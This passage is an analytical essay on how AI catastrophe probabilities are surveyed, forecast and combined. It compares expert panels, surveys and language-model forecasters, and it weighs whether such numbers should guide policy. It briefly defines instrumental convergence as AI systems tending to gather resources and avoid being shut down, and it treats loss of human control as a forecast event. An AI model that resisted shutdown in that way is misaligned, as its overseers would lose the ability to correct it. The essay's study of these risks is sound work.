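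A researcher's probability of catastrophe should depend on when they expect machines to outperform people at everything. By 2100, the world would have lived with such machines for 58 years if they arrived in 2042, but for only two years if they arrived in 2098.

### Who answers

AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. After the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. The low response rate would bias the results if the people who replied think differently from those who didn't, and researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to reply.

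If researchers who would answer 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the 51% of respondents who gave such answers would correspond to 34% of the people invited, and the median across everyone invited would be below 10%. For that group to make up only 10% of the people invited, its members would have to be more than nine times as likely to reply as everyone else.

In *FAQ*, Grace defends the survey with data from 2023, when the response rate was 15%. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", the organisers paid people to take part, and about 95% of those who answered a first question finished the survey. The known imbalances also skewed the results in different directions. Women replied less often than men and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often, but they gave higher probabilities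 of extinction or disempowerment.

Her best evidence comes from researchers who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. Their median was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Such people are unlikely to have responded out of worry about extinction, so the 5% median probably wasn't produced by campaigners replying in large numbers. The figure may still be inaccurate, because researchers who have thought little about a subject have little to base a probability on. The public also said 5% when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for a percentage.

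Other evidence links familiarity with safety arguments to greater concern. In 2025 Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. This result is compatible with Grace's, which measured how much people had thought about the subject, not which arguments they knew.

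Field's result has at least two explanations. The arguments may persuade people who study them, and if they do so on their merits, a panel of well-read experts is better informed than a random sample of researchers. Alternatively, people who find the subject far-fetched may stop reading before they reach the arguments, so that the panel leaves out people who disagree. A one-time survey cannot distinguish these explanations, but an experiment that gave the arguments to randomly chosen researchers could at least show whether reading them changes people's estimates.

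The AI Impacts sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues from which the survey drew its names.

### Three rounds and a low threshold

The Delphi study recruited people who already worked on AI risk and had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or through other participants, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other 109 respondents presumably came through professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Saeri and colleagues list among the study's limitations that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and may be most worried about their own specialty.

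In the first round, in September 2025, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk over the next five years. They did this once assuming no new safeguards and once assuming practical, cost-effective ones, and could give their reasons. In October and again in November, they saw charts of everyone's answers along with the anonymous reasons, and could revise their own answers. The procedure resembles the second private answer in the IDEA protocol, but the experts exchanged views in writing and didn't have to agree. The later forms already contained each expert's previous answers, which saved time but also made it easiest to change nothing.

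| Risk | Mean chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

A few high answers can raise a mean considerably. If nine experts say 5% and a tenth says 60%, the mean is 10.5%, which puts the risk on the list of those with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of the worst level.

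The rows also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs in both of the first two rows, so it would be wrong to treat the risks as independent. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years, but the experts never estimated that combined chance.

The threshold for catastrophe explains much of why the numbers are so high. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would $100 billion in financial losses, about a thousandth of the world's yearly output. MIT FutureTech, the MIT research group behind the project, labeled that figure "Economic collapse to global economic collapse" in its published scale. An expert who relied on the dollar figure would have been estimating a very different event from one who relied on the label. Experts were also told to rate a risk that could cause several types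 of harm by whichever type reached the highest level, so a risk could count as catastrophic by meeting only the easiest threshold.

The Delphi scale equates a million deaths with $100 billion in losses, or $100,000 per death. One of AIRO's scales equates 100,000 deaths with $220 billion, or $2.2 million per death. The Delphi scale therefore has a much lower threshold for financial losses, relative to deaths, than the AIRO scale does.

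Ordinary crime might even be enough if losses over the five years are added together. People reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. If AI progresses slowly, the median LEAP expert expects $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. Interpolating for the missing years gives a total of about $170 billion for 2026 to 2030, though AI would be responsible for only part of it.

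Press reports did not always include the definition. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that experts saw a one-in-five chance of AI acquiring dangerous weapons or doing harm on a scale that "could kill millions". That wording leaves out experts who may have been thinking of very large financial losses in a year rather than deaths.

### One person in ten

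LEAP's question about global catastrophe has a much higher threshold. AI must kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period, counted from the population at the start, which today means more than 800 million people. In the survey's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert gave this a probability of 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

In the same wave, the median expert gave a 62% probability that AI would cause a smaller disaster by 2050, defined as at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Because the threshold was lower, this was 31 times the probability the same panel gave for the larger disaster, in the same few weeks and for the same deadline.

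The smaller event also allows a comparison with the Delphi study. The LEAP experts gave a median 25% chance that such an event, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2031. Multiplying this by their median probability that it happens by 2050 gives about 16%. (The Forecasting Research Institute's wording is ambiguous, and if the 25% already allows for the chance that no such event happens, it needs no adjustment.) The highest figure in the Delphi study is 21.5% by 2030. The two groups' estimates are therefore similar when LEAP's experts consider losses of $100 billion, even though the studies' headline figures differ by a factor of about 70. The match is rough, because LEAP's event requires only 50 deaths and covers all causes together, while the Delphi study also counted harm to democracy and privacy.

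Superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70% chance, more than the experts did, and the public gave it 35%. A general habit of choosing low numbers therefore cannot explain the superforecasters' low estimates in the 2022 tournament. They seem to think AI will probably do serious damage but doubt that it will kill a tenth of humanity.

LEAP also asked its experts to imagine different rates of progress.

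| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Expectations about progress therefore account for a factor of about five by 2050 and 2100. This is too small to explain the gap between LEAP's headline figure and the Delphi study's, but it could explain much of the disagreement within a panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations who disagreed widely about what AI would achieve. A quarter gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. Another quarter gave 30% or less.

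The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had to be corrected after a reader noticed a problem with one of its early questions. The question asked people to predict how the panel would later judge the speed of AI progress, but the institute reported the answers as probabilities that progress would be fast. Someone certain that a quarter of the panel will call progress rapid would answer 25%, and so would someone who sees a one-in-four chance that the whole panel will. Only the second answer is a probability of rapid progress.

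### Four models with web access

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses forecasts from the four language models that score highest on an index of general AI capability, with no more than one from each model family. At its launch in September 2026, these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model searches the web using its own queries, reads the sources it finds, and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and a list of the most important sources. The institute takes the median of the four answers and repeats the process every week.

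On 10 September the four models' median probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity was 0.01% within a year, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For 2050, Opus 5's estimate was the lowest, at 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra's was the highest, at 7.5%. The other two must have been between 4.5% and 7.5%, because the median of four numbers is the average of the middle two. Three of the four estimates were therefore fairly close, but the models come from two companies and have access to the same websites, including those that publish the experts' estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three people working separately.

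The models' estimates have already fallen. Harford (2026) reported in October, in *The problem with P(doom)*, that the estimated risk by 2050 was less than 5%. The drop of more than a percentage point within weeks might reflect news or noise. Running the models several times on the same day would show how much is noise, a test too tedious to ask of human experts.

The institute trusts the models mainly because of their record on ordinary questions. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test. Tests of this kind are a poor measure of accuracy on small probabilities. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who says 60% when the right figure is 50% loses 0.01 per question on average. One who says 6% when the right figure is 2% loses only 0.0016, despite overstating the risk threefold. A model could therefore match the superforecasters' overall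 score and still be wrong by a factor of three about every rare event.

The subject may also be harder for the models to forecast than elections or prices. Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but that both groups have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, both gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and within months AI had apparently solved one. If the models' forecasts still underestimate AI progress, their estimates of the risk may be too low.

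*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) points to an error in the other direction. Its researchers asked language models to predict quantities whose growth accelerates and may then suddenly stop, such as cases in an epidemic or scores in a simulated strategy game. The more capable models gave worse forecasts. Their predictions continued the growth, and the upper ends of their ranges were too high. Scoring the same forecasts as yes-or-no questions hid the problem. Losses from cybercrime doubled between 2022 and 2025, so a model with this fault could overestimate the chance of very large losses if that growth slows. Nobody knows which of the two errors matters more for AIRO.

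AIRO also includes estimates that assume AI improves faster than expected. Each model predicted the top score on the capability index six months ahead, then assumed a score that it gave only a one-in-four chance of being exceeded. On that assumption, the estimates for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. These conditional estimates deserve less trust than the others. Alexander reports that when the institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on unconditional ones.

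AIRO includes forecasts of much smaller harms. Harford sees this as an advantage because people can observe smaller losses and may learn something from them about larger ones. Comparing those losses with the forecasts would show whether the models generally exaggerate or understate damage. But Taleb's objection to tournaments applies here too, because a model can be right about small losses and wrong about the largest ones.

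Researchers at the institute are also testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations. The researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. In principle, they could also check a model's forecast of a rare outcome by replaying the same position thousands of times and counting how often the outcome occurs, which is impossible with a real catastrophe. A model might pass this check and still misjudge the real world, where nobody has written down the rules.

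### The same event, different forecasters

The questions in LEAP, AIRO and the 2022 tournament covered nearly the same event, so their definitions differ little. The table combines their medians with the tournament figures from Hadshar.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI specialists, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
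| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AIRO models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The two exercises from 2026 differ by a factor of 1.6 for 2030 and a factor of three for 2050. Across all four rows, the highest figure for 2050 is about eight times the lowest. The headline results of the Delphi study and LEAP differed by a factor of about 70, so differences in definition account for most of that gap. A three- to eightfold disagreement is still large for anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

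Some of the remaining difference probably arose because the institute recruited different people. The AI specialists in the tournament, many of whom had ties to effective altruism, gave more than twice the probability that LEAP's experts did for 2050 and 2100. News from AI laboratories is unlikely to have lowered the estimates, because AI advanced faster than forecasters expected between the tournament and LEAP.

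LEAP's and AIRO's forecasts differ mainly on AI itself. For a catastrophe from any cause by 2050, the median was 4.2% among the LEAP experts and 8.5% among the models. Subtracting the medians for AI leaves 2.2% and 2.5%, which are almost equal, though subtracting medians gives only a rough guide. The forecasts also differ on timing. LEAP's medians rise by between 0.06 and 0.09 percentage points a year throughout the century, as if the danger hardly depended on how capable AI becomes. AIRO's rise by about 0.11 points a year until 2030, 0.28 from 2031 to 2050 and 0.13 after that, so the annual risk in the models' forecasts is apparently highest in the two decades after 2030.

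Forecasters can interpret even this shared event differently, because they have to decide when AI has caused a catastrophe. Some LEAP experts thought AI was becoming so involved in everything that it was hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others regarded nuclear war or a natural pandemic as separate dangers. If two countries fight a nuclear war after AI systems misread a radar signal, an expert in the first group would probably count it, and one in the second might not. These experts could agree on the chance of such a war and still give different probabilities for the shared event.

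The AI Impacts result does not fit in the table because it concerns a different event. Humanity could permanently lose power without mass deaths, and a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity but leave the survivors in charge. The surveyed researchers' median of 10% is twice LEAP's 5% for 2100, but it is unclear how much of that difference comes from the different events, the lack of a deadline in the AI Impacts question, or the different respondents.

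Putting the same question to different respondents can separate the effect of its wording from the effect of who answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) did this by giving language models the general question from the AI Impacts survey word for word. The models' answer, 10%, was the same as the researchers' median in 2024. This may not be independent support for the researchers' estimate, because the survey is well known and the models could have learned the answer from reports about it.

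## Whether AI catastrophe probabilities should guide policy

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly replied that Coxon was right and wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in FOX LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*). P(doom) is a common informal name for a person's probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, and P(doom) became a question for lawmakers and investors.

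### What the public figures refer to

Hubinger wrote that "we" at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone, but he gave the number only as his own view, so it is not the company's estimate. It is also a lower limit, so his actual estimate could be 11% or 90%. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) adds that he considered current chatbots a low extinction risk. He worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which might arise once AI systems improve themselves.

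That week the BBC programme *Newsnight* interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports that the presenter asked whether he saw a "greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans" within a decade. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but said nobody really knew how to estimate the risk sensibly. He also said it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%.

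The presenter supplied the event, the deadline and the number, so the SRI interviewers would have worried about anchoring. Hinton might have found 5% or 30% just as reasonable. His remark that 1% is too low is more informative because it was his own, and it gives a rough range even though he also said that nobody can estimate the risk.

In October Hinton put the chance of extinction at 10–20% over the coming decades, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview with the *Guardian*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained that this figure came from neither science nor research. Hinton answered that he was not predicting anything, but wanted people to understand that something extremely serious might really happen. He said nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over.

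| Person | Event | Deadline | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Above 10% |
| Hinton, September | The same, in the presenter's words | Ten years, in the question | 10% "not unreasonable" |
| Hinton, October | AI causes human extinction | Coming decades | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |

The last row may not be about extinction, since a lasting dictatorship would also count as things going very badly. Hubinger's figure is the most striking because it is at least five times the median LEAP expert's 2% for AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050, even though it is for a worse event with an earlier deadline.

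### Past cases, and decisions that cannot wait

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued that governments should not act on estimates of AI existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) reissued the essay with a new introduction, where they say the latest estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They object to forecasts of extinction and similar risks because they think a forecaster can convince a sceptic of these only through past cases, a theory, or trust in the forecaster's judgement. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the LEAP panel.

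Estimating a probability from past cases requires a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no class is simply correct, even for drivers or wars, but they think the problem is far worse for AI. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

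A comment under *ai might kill everyone*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how much the choice of reference class matters. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction in any ten years. The commenter thought humans were much more resilient than other mammals and guessed 1 in 10 million. Hubinger's figure for the same period is at least a million times higher than that guess. The concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate had started from species that met a more intelligent one, a class in which extinction is common. The extinction record of other mammals is a poor guide to a decade in which humans might build something more capable than themselves, because no other mammal has done that.

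The best reply is that governments have to decide anyway. Price points out that contested and imprecise probabilities are common in risk management, and that there is no alternative to using them when doing nothing is one of the options. Carlsmith says that people who try to influence the future often make "bets" about it, even if they never state a forecast.

Suppose that an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, and that a safeguard costing $50 billion would reduce its probability P by a tenth (invented figures). The expected benefit is

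0.1 × P × $100 trillion = P × $10 trillion,

so the safeguard is worth its price if P is above 0.5%. A government that agrees with these figures and rejects the safeguard as too expensive is acting as if P were lower than that, even if no minister has ever mentioned a probability.

This reply shows that refusing to estimate a risk does not make a decision neutral. It does not show which probability to use, but it raises a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". A government that followed this rule would choose policies as if P were zero. However high P really was, it would reject the safeguard in the example unless the safeguard had other benefits.

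They also write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk of extinction, and promise to argue for this elsewhere. That is a forecast about the same unprecedented event, so their objections to other people's forecasts apply to it too.

### No theory, and a rough threshold

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact that threatened civilisation, but the same physics applies to large and small impacts, so astronomers can extrapolate from records of thousands of small ones to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests.

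Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing comparable for AI. Some researchers have estimated when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that assumption is right, we cannot infer from it whether people would keep control of such a system. Even with a theory, forecasters would have to guess the chance that it is wrong, as with the particle collider.

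However, a government may need to know only whether the risk is above the level at which it should act, and that level can be very low for a disaster on this scale. Price calls this principle "big bang, low bar". He takes a rough standard from commercial aviation, which has about three serious accidents a year with about 100,000 flights a day, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He suggests treating that rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone. Someone unsure whether the risk is 1% or 20% does not need to settle the question, because both are at least 100,000 times the limit.

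The comparison doesn't specify what counts as a flight. If the limit applies to each new AI model and companies release a thousand models, the total allowed risk is about 1 in 10,000. If it applies to AI as a whole, the total allowed risk is only 1 in 10 million. The forum commenter's estimate for the next ten years is exactly 1 in 10 million, so not every estimate is clearly above the stricter limit.

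Every proposed action also has its own threshold, so a rough estimate is good enough for cheap measures but often too rough for expensive ones. Almost any published estimate would justify paying some researchers to study the problem. The threshold for the $50 billion safeguard is 0.5%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI extinction by 2100 a median probability of 0.38%, and AI specialists gave it 3%. If we treat extinction as the $100 trillion loss in the example, the two groups would disagree about whether to buy the safeguard.

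Price considers an obvious abuse of his principle, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities of huge losses count, a stranger could demand almost anything by describing a large enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny, but this will not satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider those probabilities unfounded. His stronger answer is to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. For AI, they include some of the field's leading scientists, although other leading scientists disagree.

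Much of this dispute is about who has to prove their case. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify their probability estimates. Price thinks those who want to set the risk aside need the stronger case, because wrongly ignoring it would do so much harm. He borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's comparison between an emergency room, which treats many healthy people to avoid missing one heart attack, and a criminal court, which lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent one.

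Both standards are sensible in their own fields, but neither suits every AI policy, because policies differ in how much harm they do if the danger isn't real. A rule that companies must report dangerous behaviour in their models would do little harm in that case, like a night's observation in hospital. A ban on publishing powerful models would take something valuable from many people who have done nothing wrong, so it needs better evidence.

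### Guesses, words and justification

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters can only ask others to trust their judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave answers indistinguishable from zero on the published graph. The participants explained their reasoning at length, but Narayanan and Kapoor found in it the same kind of speculation that anyone might produce in a conversation about superintelligent AI.

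A good track record would be a reason to trust a forecaster who gives no explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it cannot help with forecasts of AI catastrophe, because no realistic record would reveal a habit of exaggerating the probability of rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it. G does too, except that G reports 1% for any event less likely than that. If each forecasts a different set of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, each would have to make about a trillion forecasts before F had a 95% chance of having the better Brier score.

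That number is so large because most of the questions are about ordinary events, on which F and G are equally good, and because the two never answer the same question. A fairer and much shorter test would give both the same 1,000 questions about events that each have a true chance of 1 in 1,000. F says 0.1% every time and G says 1%. F gets the better Brier score unless six or more of the events happen, and the chance of that is about 6 in 10,000, so this test can detect the habit.

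In practice the objection still has force, because nobody has even a thousand independent questions that resemble AI extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Carlsmith raised this problem about himself, writing that his friends and colleagues were heavily selected for concern about AI risk and that he could correct for their influence only roughly.

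Another of their reasons is weaker. They argue that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of their range because some tournaments use a logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens. But a proper scoring rule rewards reporting the average of the possibilities, as they say in a footnote. A forecaster who thinks 0.1% and 9.9% are equally likely to be the right figure should report 5%.

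They also say that anyone who does use these estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. The tournament's later results do not support this, because the two groups were about equally accurate overall and the superforecasters were less accurate on AI.

People who don't give a number usually use a phrase such as "significant risk", which can completely hide a disagreement. Carlsmith gives this as his main reason for offering probabilities, though he says readers should hold them "very lightly". An anecdote that Narayanan and Kapoor use to argue against numbers supports him. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because her P(doom) was only 15%. Experts were bewildered, and Narayanan and Kapoor say the figure is about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic. Had Khan said only that she was an optimist,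 Narayanan and Kapoor would have thought she agreed with them. Kennedy would likewise have understood the Bay of Pigs assessment better if he had been given the 30% behind "a fair chance".

A number can expose a disagreement without giving citizens a reason for the government to act on it. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about this for figures like Hubinger's, which came in a short post without a calculation. They are less obviously right about Carlsmith's, because he gave a probability and several paragraphs of reasons for each premise, and a reader who rejects one of the probabilities can replace it and multiply again. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They praise the tournament for publishing its participants' reasoning, and think policymakers should ignore surveys that report only the combined answer.

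### Three numbers instead of one

Axios observes that within an AI laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while other people hear it as they would hear a 10% chance that their plane will crash. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposed separating these two meanings by asking an expert for three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I).

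Lohn explains them with a six-sided die. A person has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and does not know what is on the other three. C is therefore 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6. He calls C the Belief that the die will show a star. He calls C + I, here 4/6, the Plausibility of a star, which is what remains after removing the evidence against it. Both terms come from the Dempster-Shafer theory of evidence.

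Belief in a star and Belief in a blank do not have to add up to 1. Lohn gives the example of a witness who is reliable 80% of the time and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The jury has a Belief of 80% in his guilt but none in his innocence, because the 20% chance that the witness is unreliable is not evidence that he is innocent.

To turn the three numbers into a probability, Lohn uses

P = C / (C + N).

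For the die, this gives 1/3, the share of stars among the sides the person has seen. It assumes the hidden sides are like the visible ones. Someone who thought each hidden side was equally likely to be a star or a blank would count half of the hidden sides as stars and get 1/6 + 1/4, or 42%. The difference is small for the die but very large for AI risk. Lohn made up two sets of numbers that reproduce the estimates of the sceptics and the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate.

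| Group | C, N, I | C / (C + N) | Ignorance split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5 | 0.1% | 25% |
| Concerned | 0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998 | 25% | 50% |

Lohn uses this example to show that the two groups could have the same Belief in a catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they do not know. This possibility is worth checking, but the estimates differ by a factor of 250 with one conversion and a factor of two with the other, and the experts' answers do not determine which conversion is right.

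The formula is also least stable when people know the least. If the concerned group's N were 0.0045 instead of 0.0015, their probability would fall from 25% to 10%. People who struggle to tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000 on a probability wheel cannot judge their own certainty to within a few thousandths.

Plausibility has a different weakness. It is close to 100% for any event that people have hardly any evidence against, even if they have no reason to expect it. For the concerned group it is 99.85%, and Lohn thinks such alarmingly large numbers may motivate governments to act more aggressively. But a government that acted on Plausibility alone would have to prepare for every disaster that nobody could rule out.

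Lohn does not claim that his method would give more accurate estimates, and he says that Belief and Plausibility are as hard to elicit as probabilities. He advises policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against. The answers would show whether an expert said 10% because of good evidence on both sides or for lack of any, and nobody would have to convert the answers into a single figure.

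### Two experts and a hidden starting point

Conversion is unavoidable when an analyst wants to combine several experts' estimates. In Lohn's example, one expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 15% and another at 20%. The analyst first has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. Suppose they represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen. Multiplying each of the first expert's two percentages by each of the second's gives four products.

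| | Second expert: catastrophe (0.20) | Second expert: none (0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| First expert: catastrophe (0.15) | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| First expert: none (0.85) | 0.17 | 0.68 |

In two of the cells the experts contradict each other, and these add up to 0.29. Dempster's rule throws the contradictions away and rescales the rest, so the combined probability is

0.03 / (0.03 + 0.68) = 0.042, or 4.2%.

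Yager's rule, a common alternative, counts the 0.29 as ignorance, which gives catastrophe a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. If the 85% and 80% had been treated as ignorance too, both rules would give a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%. The same two statements, "15%" and "20%", can therefore give a Belief of 3%, 4.2% or 32%.

Dempster's 4.2% is lower than either expert's figure. This makes sense only if both experts started from a higher probability and found evidence that lowered it. To see the effect of the starting point, we can write each probability as odds, P/(1 − P). If the experts started from the same odds O₀ and then saw independent evidence, their separate conclusions O₁ and O₂ combine to

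O = O₁ × O₂ / O₀.

Here O₁ is 0.15/0.85 = 0.176 and O₂ is 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, and their product is 0.0441. If both experts started at 50%, O₀ is 1, so the combined odds are 0.0441 and the probability is 4.2%, the same as with Dempster's rule. If they started at 1%, O₀ is 1/99, so the combined odds are 0.0441 × 99 = 4.37 and the probability is 81%.

| Both experts started at | Combined probability |
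|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 1% | 81% |
| 0.1% | 98% |

If two experts working independently each move from 50% to 15%, each has found strong evidence against a catastrophe, and together they should make us less worried than either would alone. If they each move from 1% to 15%, they have found strong evidence for one, and together they should worry us much more. Any rule for combining their estimates therefore assumes a starting probability, even if it is unstated. Lohn mentions in a footnote that ignorance acts as a starting probability of 50%, but he does not show how much the combined estimate depends on it. This starting probability is a base rate, which Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody has for AI.

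Few AI experts have independent evidence, since most have read the same arguments. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which for two equally weighted probabilities means taking the geometric mean of the odds. This method needs no starting point, and it combines 15% and 20% into about 17%. An analyst who does not know how much evidence the experts share cannot tell whether the combined probability should be near 17% or near one of the figures in the table.

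### One number or a range

An expert whose evidence does not support any particular number could report a range. The philosopher James Joyce has defended this as the right response to poor evidence. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and a second may be biased in either direction to an unknown degree. Most people would give heads a probability of 50% for both. The chance of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024 for the fair coin, but for the second coin it depends on how likely the person thinks each degree of bias is.

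If all degrees of bias are equally likely, the chance of ten heads is 1 in 11. If the coin is certain to have either two heads or two tails, the chance is 1 in 2. Both assumptions fit the original 50%, and the person has no evidence for either. On Joyce's view, someone who settles on one of them is pretending to have information they lack. Joyce thinks they should keep every set of probabilities that the evidence allows, like a committee whose members disagree, and firmly believe only what all the members accept.

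However, a range of probabilities can narrow with evidence only if it excludes the most extreme values at the start. Suppose the range includes every probability between 0 and 1, and new evidence then favours catastrophe by 100 to 1. A starting probability of 1 in a million rises to about 1 in 10,000, but one of 1 in 100 million rises only to about 1 in a million. However strong the evidence, some probabilities stay near zero, so the range never narrows. For AI risk, deciding which values to exclude requires a judgement about which starting points are reasonable, so using a range does not avoid the problem of the missing base rate either.

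The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that subjective probabilities should be single numbers. He asked how someone who assigns a range of probabilities to a claim H would respond to two bets on H, offered one immediately after the other.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |

Taking both bets gains $5 whatever happens, so refusing both is a mistake. For someone with a single probability P, bet A is worth 15 − 25P dollars on average, which is positive when P is below 60%. Bet B is worth 25P − 10 dollars, which is positive when P is above 40%. Every probability is below 60% or above 40%, so that person always wants at least one of the bets.

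Now suppose that the person's probabilities range from 10% to 80%. Bet A then has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50, and bet B between −$7.50 and $10. If a person may refuse any bet that has a negative expected value at some probability in the range, they may refuse A, then refuse B, and miss the $5 that accepting both would have guaranteed.

A defender of ranges can answer that the person should consider the bets together and plan to take both. Elga objects that after refusing bet A, the person faces bet B alone. Bet B's possible gains and losses are the same as if nobody had offered bet A, so it is odd for the refused offer to affect the decision. Defenders can accept this oddity, as people do when they keep to a plan, but it counts against their view.

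Elga's argument is about how to make decisions and leaves open which single probability the evidence supports, while Joyce's argument about how to describe the evidence doesn't include a complete rule for making decisions. A government could use both by publishing the range of probabilities, along with the number in it that the finance ministry will use for decisions and the reason for choosing that number.

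### Buying a safeguard with a range

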